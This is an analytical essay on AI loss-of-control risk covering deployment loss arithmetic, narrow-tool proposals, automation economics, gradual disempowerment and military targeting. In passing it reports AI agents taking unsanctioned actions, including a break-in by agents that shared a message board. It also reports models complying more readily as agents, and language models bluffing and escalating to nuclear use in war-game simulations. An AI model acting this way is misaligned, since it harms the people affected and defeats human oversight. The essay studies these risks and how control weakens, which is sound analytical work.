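Suppose a museum and a power company use the same model. At the museum, agents catalogue old photographs in a database that staff can restore from a backup. At the power company, agents open and close circuits on the grid. Each organisation's expected daily loss is

runs per day × rate of unsanctioned actions × share not caught in time × loss from each.

| | Museum | Power company |
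|---|---|---|
| Runs per day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 2 per 100,000 runs | 2 per 100,000 runs |
| Share not caught in time | 10% | 50% |
| Loss from each uncaught action | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Uncaught actions | One every 50 days | One every 10 days |
| Expected daily loss | $20 | $1 million |

The numbers are illustrative. The rate is close to the one Anthropic's July search implies, but nobody has measured the other figures for any real museum or power company. The model behaves equally badly in both places, but the expected loss is 50,000 times higher at the power company.

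If the power company relied only on a better-behaved model to close that gap, the rate of unsanctioned actions would have to fall from 2 per 100,000 runs to 4 per 10 billion to bring its expected loss down to $20 a day. At 10,000 runs a day, that would average one unsanctioned action about every 685 years, so the company could never confirm the rate from its own experience.

Changing the deployment is quicker. Suppose the company lets the agent only propose operations, has an engineer carry them out, and keeps the agent away from the largest circuits. If the engineer misses 1% of the bad proposals and the worst one costs $100,000, the expected loss is $200 a day. The engineer may well start approving proposals with little scrutiny, as the loan officer did. If half the bad proposals get through again, the loss rises to $10,000 a day. That is fifty times the planned loss but still a hundredth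 of the original figure, because the limit on the largest circuits doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the rate is a property of the model, but Anthropic's records showed that it also depends on how many opportunities the model has. An agent on a power company's network probably has more opportunities than one in a museum's photograph archive. If the power company agent's rate were ten times higher, the expected loss would be $10 million a day.

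An average also doesn't show how losses are spread over time. A company that loses $1 million a day for ten years loses about $3.65 billion, the same as a company that loses nothing for ten years and then has one disaster of that size. The first company would notice the problem within weeks, while the second would have excellent safety records until the disaster. The average is a poor guide to a loss that nobody could recover from, such as the permanent loss of control in the strict definition, because there is no long run over which losses could average out.

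Linked failures raise the average loss when too many happen at once for people to check. Otherwise, if each unsanctioned action does the same damage however many happen together, linking them doesn't change the average. The museum expects 73 unsanctioned actions a year. If they are spread out, staff catch 90% of them and miss about seven. If all 73 happen on one day, perhaps because the same update reached every agent, and staff can check only ten, they will miss about 64. The yearly loss rises from about $7,300 to $64,000, although the number of unsanctioned actions is the same. The worry is practical, since the agents in the July break-in shared a model and a message board.

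A single figure for the share of mistakes people catch also hides the hazards that affect it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists hazards such as systems that work too fast for people to detect and stop a mistake, monitoring data that passes through automated filters before it reaches a person, and arrangements that make a safe shutdown impossible. A company could estimate that 10% of mistakes go uncaught while these hazards make the true figure worse. In the worst case, staff catch the mistake but can't safely switch the system off.

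The formula also counts only unsanctioned actions, so an agent that does exactly what its owner authorised has a loss of zero, however much it harms other people.

### The case for narrow tools

If most of the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, developers could avoid combining them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued for this at the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul (Viet Nam News, 2026). He wants developers to build narrow tools for specific problems, such as protein folding. He argued that a narrow system usually fails within its task, while a general agent can fail in many more ways, and its developers can't predict exactly how.

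A system becomes harder to test as it gets more possible actions and longer tasks. A system that can take three different actions in a task three steps long has 27 possible sequences, and a tester could try them all in an afternoon. With twenty actions and ten steps, there are about ten trillion. Most of these would be harmless nonsense, but nobody can check them all, so the tester has to trust that the untested sequences resemble the tested ones.

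Yampolskiy would regulate narrow tools as little as possible when they affect only the people who choose to use them. He wants developers of more powerful systems to prove that those systems are safe, as carmakers and drug companies must do for their products. He opposes building superintelligence until people know how to control it. Since he believes nobody can control something far more intelligent than people, he accepts that this amounts to a ban. He isn't asking companies to withdraw the AI they already sell.

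Aguirre develops the idea in more detail and calls the alternative "Tool AI". Besides narrow programs, it could include a very capable general system that only answered questions, or a general assistant that acted alone but was not especially clever. He thinks such tools could provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". Medical researchers, he argues, need better instruments, not a data centre full of artificial geniuses. Narrow systems can also take far less computation to train. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

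To push companies toward safer designs, Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computing power that goes into any one system, and a liability rule that depends on the design. A developer whose system was highly autonomous, general and capable would be strictly liable for harm, as people who use explosives already are. If the system lacked any of these properties, the victim would have to show fault. This would give companies a financial reason to remove properties they didn't need. Casper and colleagues point out that people often use the most advanced models for simple questions and summaries, so many companies could probably manage with less advanced ones.

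General systems are more useful than narrow ones for a great deal of work. A business that wants its complaints answered, its stock reordered and its accounts reconciled would need three narrow tools and someone to pass information between them, whereas one general agent could do all of it. Casper and colleagues admit that methods for limiting dangerous capabilities are "not always reliable or competitive". It can also be hard to keep a system narrow. Aguirre himself notes that driving looks like a narrow task, but a car needs a broad understanding of the world to do it reliably.

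Aguirre accepts that his plan would delay some cures and calls this "a real cost". He argues that people can build the more powerful systems later, once they know how to do so safely, while nobody can undo a catastrophe. This is a good argument if the delay is short or the danger is large. He adds that almost everyone would still get the benefits after a delay, though that excludes people who die before the delayed cures arrive.

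The other objection is that users can turn a tool into an agent. A chatbot that only answers questions becomes an agent when someone writes a short program that carries out its answers, sends back the results and prompts it for the next step. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be bad at planning, or to avoid questions about what action to take. But a model that avoided such questions couldn't tell someone what to do about a leaking boiler, so customers would have a strong reason to buy from a developer whose model answered them.

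Many people want agents enough to accept the risk. Casper and colleagues report that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history in early 2026. They also link its agents to several security and alignment concerns. Yampolskiy said in a talk in Seoul that he sees people give an agent on their computer access to "everything: email, banking, passwords".

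The proposals are strongest for systems whose underlying model is narrow, since no short program will turn AlphaFold into an office assistant. They are much weaker for a general model in a restricted product, because the restriction lasts only as long as the company keeps possession of the model and checks how customers use it. A narrow tool can also be dangerous if someone misuses it. Aguirre would put an expert system for virology under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive.

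### Is a good direction enough?

Even if developers did everything critics ask and pointed AI at purposes that benefit most people, the organisations using it could still direct it towards narrower ones. For example, managers at a hospital where an agent runs the waiting list could tell it to put the sickest patients first, which serves broad interests, or to favour the patients who bring in the most money and hide this from the others, which serves narrow ones.

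| | Instructions serve broad interests | Instructions serve narrow interests |
|---|---|---|
| The system follows them | The sickest patients get earlier appointments | Profitable patients move ahead, and sicker ones wait without knowing why |
| The system does not follow them | The agent cancels referrals to make the list look shorter, and sick patients lose their place | Nobody can predict who gains, and both the patients and the owners may lose |

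Managers who choose the left-hand column get what they wanted only in the top row. If the agent cancels referrals, patients lose their places despite the managers' good intentions. Choosing a good direction therefore helps only if the system follows it. Following instructions is not enough either, because the agent in the top right-hand cell is perfectly aligned with its owners and the outcome is still bad.

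Suppose an AI system does 100 units of good for the public when it follows broad instructions, 100 units of harm when it follows narrow ones, and 50 units of harm when it ignores either kind. If it obeys half the time, the average result is +25 under broad instructions and −75 under narrow ones. If it obeys nine times in ten, the averages are +85 and −95. With these rough numbers, better alignment makes the choice of direction matter more and makes the narrowly directed system more harmful.

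The second result depends on disobedience being less harmful than obeying narrow instructions. If a system that ignores its instructions does 1,000 units of damage, better alignment improves the average under narrow instructions too, from −550 to −190. Disagreement over which harm is worse is much of what separates Acemoglu from researchers who put alignment first. Alignment without better owners could make matters worse if the worst an AI system can do is serve the wrong people faithfully, but it is worth having even under a greedy owner if a disobedient system could do far more damage than that owner would. The evidence can't settle this yet, because nobody has seen the worst that either a disobedient system or an obedient one can do.

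Alignment would not prevent every malfunction either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* separates misalignment from what it calls pure malfunction, in which a system breaks. When users asked early GPT models about a certain string of text, the models explained the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare that they had never learned to use it. That kind of failure is harmless in a chatbot but might not be in the power company's agent.

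Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful orders, so that the hospital's agent would refuse to hide its ranking from patients. The patients' protection would then depend on the developer's judgement about which orders are harmful. Models also often become more compliant when they are used as agents, so a model that refuses an order as a chatbot may still carry it out as an agent.

If an AI system obeys one person, everyone else can lose control of it. Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. They add that some people who grow attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons. It is unclear how common these motives are, or whether people who have them could direct a future system to undermine human control.

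AI systems can produce a bad result even when each one follows good instructions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement, because systems that each work exactly as trained could still be hazardous in combination. Suppose a supplier has 100 doses of a drug a week. Two hospitals normally order 40 each and a small clinic orders 20. Each hospital's agent has the sensible instruction never to run out. After a late delivery, each of these agents doubles its order twice, to 160. The supplier's agent divides the stock in proportion to the orders, as instructed, and the clinic gets about 6 doses instead of 20. More obedient agents would have done the same. A limit on how much any customer's order could rise in a week would have saved most of the clinic's supply, but somebody would have had to think of it and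 have the authority to impose it on all three customers.

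## What happens when AI is developed for economic advantage?

A hospital can decide what to tell its AI agents, but it can buy only the kinds that developers have chosen to build. Developers build what they expect to sell, which depends on what customers expect to pay for itself. Economists call this directed technological change, meaning that incentives influence which technologies people invent as well as how many. For example, if hiring people becomes more expensive, more inventors will work on machines that replace workers.

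Acemoglu has worked on this idea for more than twenty years. For AI, he is most concerned with the choice between systems that take over workers' tasks and systems that extend what workers can do. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics. The first talks "any kid with a screwdriver" through an inspection, so the airline no longer needs to pay for a mechanic's training. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then deal with more difficult faults. The third helps mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft, a job that hardly anybody does yet. All three could use similar AI, but the first would lower mechanics' pay and the third would give them new skills to sell.

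Under one definition, a pro-worker technology makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Only technologies that create new tasks clearly meet that definition. Fibre-optic cable gave electricians work that required new expertise, whereas a robot that installed the cable would make that expertise worthless. An electric cable stripper has mixed effects, because electricians finish more jobs but may earn less for each. So does a tool that lets novices do experts' work, because the novices gain but the experts face more competition.

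New tasks matter a great deal in the long run. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that automation lowers prices and raises productivity, but argue that companies automate too much and invest too little in tools that create new work.

### How taxes can favour the machine

Suppose a firm can pay a worker 80 a day or run a machine that does the same job for 90. The government adds a 25% payroll tax to the wage and a 5% tax to the cost of the machine.

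| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | 80 | 90 |
| Tax | 20 | 4.50 |
| Cost to the firm | 100 | 94.50 |

The firm buys the machine and saves 5.50 a day. The government collects 15.50 less, so the firm and the government together are 10 worse off, which is how much more the machine costs than the worker before tax. With no taxes, or with the same tax rate on the worker and the machine, the firm would have kept the worker.

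At these tax rates, the firm will automate whenever the machine costs less than about 95 before tax. Any machine that costs between 80 and 95 replaces a worker who could have done the job more cheaply. A machine that cost 50 would replace the worker under any of these taxes, and the saving would be real. So the tax gap matters only for machines that are barely worth buying, which Acemoglu calls "so-so" automation. Society loses little by doing without them, and the workers they would have replaced may avoid large losses.

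The rates in the example are close to the real ones. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at between 25.5% and 33.5%. The effective rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the tax reforms of 2017. (The example simplifies how these taxes work, since the tax on capital falls on the income a machine earns rather than on its running cost.)

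One model puts the best tax rates at about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Switching to them would raise employment by about 4%, but the gain in overall welfare would be worth only 0.38% of consumption. The model depends on estimates of how people respond to taxes, and it predates generative AI. Its results suggest that the tax code pushes companies towards automation, but not that it explains most of what they do.

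The Tax Foundation, an American research group, objects that this analysis overlooks the productive things workers can do after a machine replaces them. But the worker in the example does quickly find another job, worth 80, and the loss is still 10. If she remains unemployed and values her free time at only 60, the loss rises to 30. The objection is stronger against the estimates of how much employment would rise, which depend on how easily people find work.

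### Profit without productivity

Besides taxes, workers' bargaining power can lead a firm to automate too much. Suppose a workshop earns 1,000 a day from a product that only its experienced staff can make. The staff bargain for 500, and the owner keeps 500. A machine would let the owner hire less experienced people for 300 in total, but output would fall to 900. The owner would then keep 600, less the cost of the machine. If the machine costs less than 100 a day, the owner is better off even though the workshop produces less, because the experienced staff have lost their bargaining power. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere.

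Developers have their own reasons to focus on automation. The leading companies already know how to sell it, and start-ups often build what those companies might buy. Many in the industry also regard AGI as their field's highest goal. A company that expects machines to match any employee within a few years has little reason to invest in tools that help employees. In Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025), Acemoglu warned that even if nobody ever builds AGI, the race for it could do harm by drawing money and talent away from more useful tools.

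This part of the argument is harder to test than the part about taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that firms may neglect pro-worker tools because they are less profitable or don't work well enough. They also admit that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes towards automation, and they rely on an informal reading of the market.

### What the payroll records show

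The closest thing to a measurement is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then compares employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

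| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | About +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of jobs | About +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | About −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | About +10% |

Overall, they found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But for every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. For every 100 in less exposed jobs, there were 110. They report this as a 19% gap, because 89 is 19% below 110. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated a fifth of young people's jobs in the exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

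Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work, especially for experienced workers. This is what Acemoglu's theory would predict. However, the measure of how people use AI comes from requests to Anthropic's Claude, which may not represent how employers use AI.

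Other explanations are possible. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed the earlier findings to interest rates. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persists when they account for interest rates and remote work, or leave out technology firms. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

Education is a more serious problem. The gap shrinks among occupations with similar levels of education, which could mean that employers cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education might also remove part of AI's real effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations.

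Some of the divergence between exposed and less exposed jobs also began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The three economists point out that by November 2022 the exposed jobs had returned to roughly their earlier position, so the later fall was not just a return to normal. The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the new results, reports that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

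They also changed their headline measure. Their first version, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline after adjusting for what was happening at each firm. The 19% figure leaves out that adjustment, and without it the first figure would have been 15%. So the gap grew by four points in about a year, not six. The adjusted estimates still show a decline, but they now depend more on the researchers' choices.

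SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing counts against the claim that AI caused the fall, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Several other studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, including work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag and by Gimbel and colleagues, found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. Brookings describes the research as still in its "first inning".

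AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though nobody knows yet by how much. This is weak evidence that companies are choosing automation across the economy, and stronger evidence that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it.

### Can governments steer AI towards workers?

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine kinds of policy, including equal taxes on labour and automation, stricter antitrust enforcement, a greater say for workers, and payment for people whose work companies use to train AI. They are most hopeful about health care and education, where the American government already pays many of the bills. Public insurance covered 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health spending in 2023. The government has also changed the technology hospitals use. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, the share of hospitals with electronic health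 records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade.

Some of the tools they want already exist. A delivery company in China built a chatbot into its app to make phone calls for couriers with hearing impairments, and the gap between their customer reviews and other couriers' disappeared. An assistant for cleaners in the Pacific Northwest explains how to remove stubborn stains and checks finished work by camera. The same technology could help an employer watch and discipline the cleaners. Acemoglu and colleagues think it may differ little from the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They cannot predict whether employers will use the assistant this way, which makes it hard for a government to subsidise the version that helps workers.

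The economist Joshua Gans objects that the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability makes that ability less valuable. Teaching everyone to read made literacy less valuable to the few who already had it, but people don't consider schools anti-worker. Gans also thinks economists can rarely predict who will gain from a technology. He wants them to start by identifying something the market fails to price, such as pollution, and he finds no clear link between such a failure and the nine policies. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) similarly argues that millions of business decisions, rather than plans made in Washington, shape a technology's effects on jobs.

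These objections are strong against any policy that requires officials to decide in advance which tools will help workers, but weaker against tax reform. Gans asks for a specific price distortion to be identified, and the different tax rates on workers and machines are one. A government can remove this distortion without judging any particular tool. Firms would then automate only where it saved resources, though they might still automate a lot.

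### What if institutions no longer need people?

When a machine replaces a worker, the income that paid her wages goes to the machine's owner. If this happens often enough, a few owners become much richer and can spend some of that money influencing laws and public opinion. Acemoglu fears this outcome most, and in it identifiable people are still in charge.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a different danger, one that doesn't require anyone to be in charge. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people to do the work, pay taxes and staff the army. This dependence puts pressure on them, as votes, boycotts and complaints do, but it is harder to notice because no modern society has ever been without it.

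In the American economy, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of income. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI replaced most workers, companies would have less reason to produce what people want, and governments would have less reason to respond to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens largely because they depended on them for labour, taxes and soldiers.

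Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, of which 80 billion comes from people's wages and spending and 20 billion from AI companies. A general strike that halved people's incomes would cost the government 40 billion. If AI takes over most work and the proportions reverse, the same strike would cost 10 billion. Citizens keep the same rights, but they can no longer put much pressure on the government by refusing to work.

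People could lose control of AI without any system rebelling. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision falls behind one that does not. Regulators have decades of rules about employing people but few about using AI, which makes AI cheaper to use. When people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, and the machines become more necessary. The payroll records suggest how this dependence could begin. Experienced workers have practical knowledge they acquired as juniors, so a firm that stops hiring juniors will eventually run short of experienced people and have to rely more on AI.

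Changes in one institution also make the others harder to correct. Voters might ask the government for a law to protect jobs, but companies that profit from AI could spend money opposing it, and AI-written news and entertainment could influence what voters want.

This would be passive loss of control, as in the lending office, but on the scale of a country. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it. Their argument is the strongest support in this debate for the view that the direction of AI matters more than its obedience. But it also counts against the conclusion of Acemoglu's 2024 essay that researchers should worry less about losing control, because ordinary business choices could lead to a loss of control that might be impossible to reverse.

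Tools that create new work for people would raise wages, as Acemoglu hopes, and also keep companies and governments dependent on people. A policy promoting such tools might therefore have some value as protection against disempowerment even if it failed to increase productivity. How much value would depend on how likely disempowerment is.

### What might stop it

Votes don't depend on having a job. Governments pay close attention to pensioners, whose work they no longer need, because pensioners vote. This is good evidence that law and elections can protect people without economic leverage. It is less reassuring for a society where almost everyone is in the pensioners' position, because today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire on the same terms and so have a reason to defend pensions.

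Every household could also hold shares in AI companies and live on dividends instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income could keep people well off. But a household that lives entirely on dividends cannot earn back its losses as a worker can, so it depends on the state to protect its property. Ownership therefore helps only if the government continues to serve citizens it no longer needs.

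*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, argues that these routes to disempowerment still rely on AI being misaligned and are much less worrying than AI that seeks power. If AI systems faithfully served the people they worked for, those people could ask them to invest their money, explain new laws and warn them when they were losing influence. This works for people with capable AI systems of their own, but a company's agents would serve the company. If they did so perfectly, its owners would gain most of the power. The argument therefore makes it seem less likely that nobody will be in charge, but it does little to rule out control by a few owners.

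Others expect people to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In these scenarios, he writes, every feedback makes the problem worse. History also contains plenty of feedback that counteracts problems, including strikes, political movements and changes of public mood. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps long before it does it, so the worst disruption could come from fear of AI's arrival.

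He is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but his argument doesn't show that the resistance would win. Hollywood's screenwriters welcomed word processors because they saved time, but went on strike in 2023 partly because AI threatened to replace their skill. A strike puts pressure on studios because they still need writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance is most effective early on, when fewer people see a reason for it.

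Adoption may also be slow. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo report that workers' share of income in American nonfarm private business fell from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017. At that rate, the share would take almost 300 years to reach zero. If AGI is as distant as Acemoglu expects, people would also remain necessary for much of the economy.

But change that starts slowly may not stay slow. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, but then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Good wages and high employment today are therefore consistent with both the hopeful and the worrying forecast. Labour's share of income and the share of government revenue that comes from people's work would be more useful warning signs.

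Finally, the gains might outweigh the harm. Suppose people receive 60 of the 100 units an economy produces. AI then increases production to 1,000 units, but people's share falls to 12%, so they receive 120. They are twice as rich but control a much smaller share of the economy. Many people would accept that trade. Kulveit and colleagues consider it a great loss even if nobody becomes poorer, because humanity would no longer decide how most of its resources were used.

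The bargain could also fail if AI companies drive up the price of land and energy, which households need too. If people originally spent half their income on housing, food and power, and those prices tripled while others stayed the same, what they used to buy for 60 would cost 120, and the whole gain would disappear. People could vote to take a larger share from the owners of AI, but only if their votes still influenced a government that no longer needed their work.

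## What happens when AI is deployed for military power?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to control AI carefully because careless companies can lose their customers or licences. Armies don't have customers, and the two leave military AI out of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calling it "an area of concern". Their argument against alarm therefore does not cover AI weapons built by governments. In September 2026 they listed military AI among the specific risks that need investment in defences.

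The exclusion also limits their argument about competition between countries. They see no obvious reason for governments to race each other into using unsafe AI, because an accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it. They compare AI with nuclear power, which led to no arms race and met a backlash in many countries because people feared local accidents. They accept that nuclear weapons did lead to an arms race. Armies use weapons on people in other countries, so the voters who could punish a government for a failure are often not the people it harmed.

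### Secrecy, haste and harm that nobody can undo

The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public. Bloomberg's journalists obtained the document in June, and the only public edition dates from 2018, according to their article *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV. Outsiders discovered some of what OpenAI's agents had done because the agents wrote on a public wiki, but they can't observe a classified targeting system this way. Even after an attack, public information doesn't always establish how much a person was involved, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

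Armies also have a reason to hurry that most organisations lack. A hospital that spends a year testing an agent loses a year of benefits, while an army that does the same may face an enemy that has already deployed its own. The doctrine cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons why American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

Narayanan and Kapoor also count on AI systems having to prove themselves in less important work before anyone trusts them with more. An army can run exercises, but an exercise has no real enemy trying to fool the system, so a system could pass every one and still fail early in a war. The digital rights group EFF warns that people can trick or hack AI that selects targets.

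Mistakes in war are also permanent. A company that lets an AI agent pay its invoices can keep each transfer reversible for a day, but nobody can reverse an air strike. Bengio and colleagues say three features of a deployment affect its risk. One of them, criticality, is therefore extreme for a weapon, whichever model runs it.

### How control weakens while every machine obeys

Suppose a program proposes targets and one officer has ten hours to review them. She has six minutes for each if it proposes 100, but 36 seconds if it proposes 1,000. In both cases the program works as its designers intended, and no strike goes ahead without her approval. But 36 seconds is only enough to read the summary, while six minutes would let her check how old the photographs are, what stands next door and whether a second source agrees.

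Suppose she catches 80% of the wrong targets when she has six minutes and 20% when she has 36 seconds, and never rejects a correct one.

| | 100 targets | 1,000 targets | 1,000 targets, better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 6 minutes | 36 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Wrong targets proposed | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong targets she catches | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong strikes she approves | 2 | 80 | 8 |
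| Wrong strikes as a share of all strikes | 2.2% | 8.2% | 0.8% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. Ten times as many targets lead to forty times as many wrong strikes, because the program makes more mistakes and she catches a smaller share of them. Her commander could restore the six minutes by assigning ten officers, but would then lose much of the time and labour the program was supposed to save.

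The better program creates a different problem. It makes one mistake in every 100 proposals, or one an hour at her pace, and she notices one of those mistakes every five hours. For nearly the whole shift, checking seems pointless to her, as it came to seem to the loan officer over two years.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in the Gaza war had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom an AI system called Lavender marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers knew that about one in ten of the system's choices was wrong, according to the report, which relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently.

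Better-controlled evidence comes from a non-military annotation experiment, cited by Bengio and colleagues, in which people corrected an AI less often when doing so took extra effort. No lives were at stake, so an officer might be more careful. But each correction is also a greater burden for an officer with 900 targets still to review.

The revised American doctrine would change what happens when the officer does nothing. It describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates each action, and future systems in which AI initiates actions while a person monitors them. Suppose the officer can properly examine only 100 of the 1,000 targets. Strikes on the other 900 would wait if each needed her approval, but would go ahead without a proper check if she were only monitoring.

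The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine also cautions against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use, but that doesn't give the officer more time to decide.

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, see the danger in how these systems affect the people who use them, and set aside the "fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity". They recall Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and feared that military systems designed for efficiency would weaken human judgement and dilute responsibility. On this view, an army can suffer a passive loss of control over its own use of force even when all its machines work as instructed.

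### Could AI make force more precise?

Governments that want military AI argue that it can spare civilians. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump in June, expects AI to enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". In the last column of the table, the better program cuts the share of strikes that hit the wrong target from 2.2% to 0.8%. The number of wrong strikes still rises from two to eight, because the army carries out almost eleven times as many strikes. If it used the better program and kept to 100 targets, it would make one wrong strike about every five days. So AI can make each strike more accurate and still increase the harm to civilians if the army also uses it to strike more often.

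An army can also use AI to look for mistakes. According to NDTV, several targeting experts have suggested that software could automatically compare a proposed target with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. A few weeks before the military approved the revised doctrine, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV does not attribute the strike to AI, but a comparison with a public map might flag a school next to a military base.

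Suppose the software marks ten of the officer's 100 targets as doubtful. She could spend 42 minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of the other 90, and still finish in ten hours. She would barely look at any mistake the software missed, but most of her attention would go where she is most likely to need it.

People can therefore use the same technology to carry out more strikes or to scrutinize strikes more closely. The Pentagon wants both. The revised doctrine contains new material on reducing harm to civilians, and it also says AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations". The argument from precision would be much stronger if armies published how many strikes they made with and without AI and how many civilians died, but secrecy makes that unlikely.

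### Language models in simulated crises

AI can also influence decisions far larger than a single strike. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

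On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement, so the models could bluff. They chose from 30 options, from total surrender to thermonuclear launch. Payne described each option in words without ranking them, so the models had to judge which were more extreme.

The models threatened nuclear strikes in 20 of the 21 games (95%), according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). In a summary of the results that Belshaw relays in *It's so over*, the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all the games. In three quarters of them, they also threatened to use strategic nuclear weapons, which are meant for an enemy's homeland, but strategic attacks were rare. No model accommodated its opponent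 or withdrew, even when it was losing. At most, the models reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a time limit, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a limit. Payne describes one model as apparently passive until it faced defeat at a deadline, when it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. A defence ministry that tested that model only without deadlines would have considered it cautious.

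These results don't show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The study has not been through peer review, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, and it included only 21 games. Developers have since released newer models. Every game ended with a winner, which may encourage aggression in a way that real diplomacy does not. Payne also had the game occasionally replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one and tell only that model, so a few of the escalations were accidents. Only AI systems played, so the results can't show whether people would have done better.

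In an earlier study from 2024 that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the way the researchers presented the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. Rivera and colleagues found the same year that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Payne criticises such studies for relying mostly on single decisions or very simple games, which his own longer games avoid. These studies all give reason not to assume that a language model will be cautious, though they share the limits of any simulation.

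Payne doesn't expect governments to let AI launch missiles. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is more concerned that models already advise the people who make strategy. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and risk.

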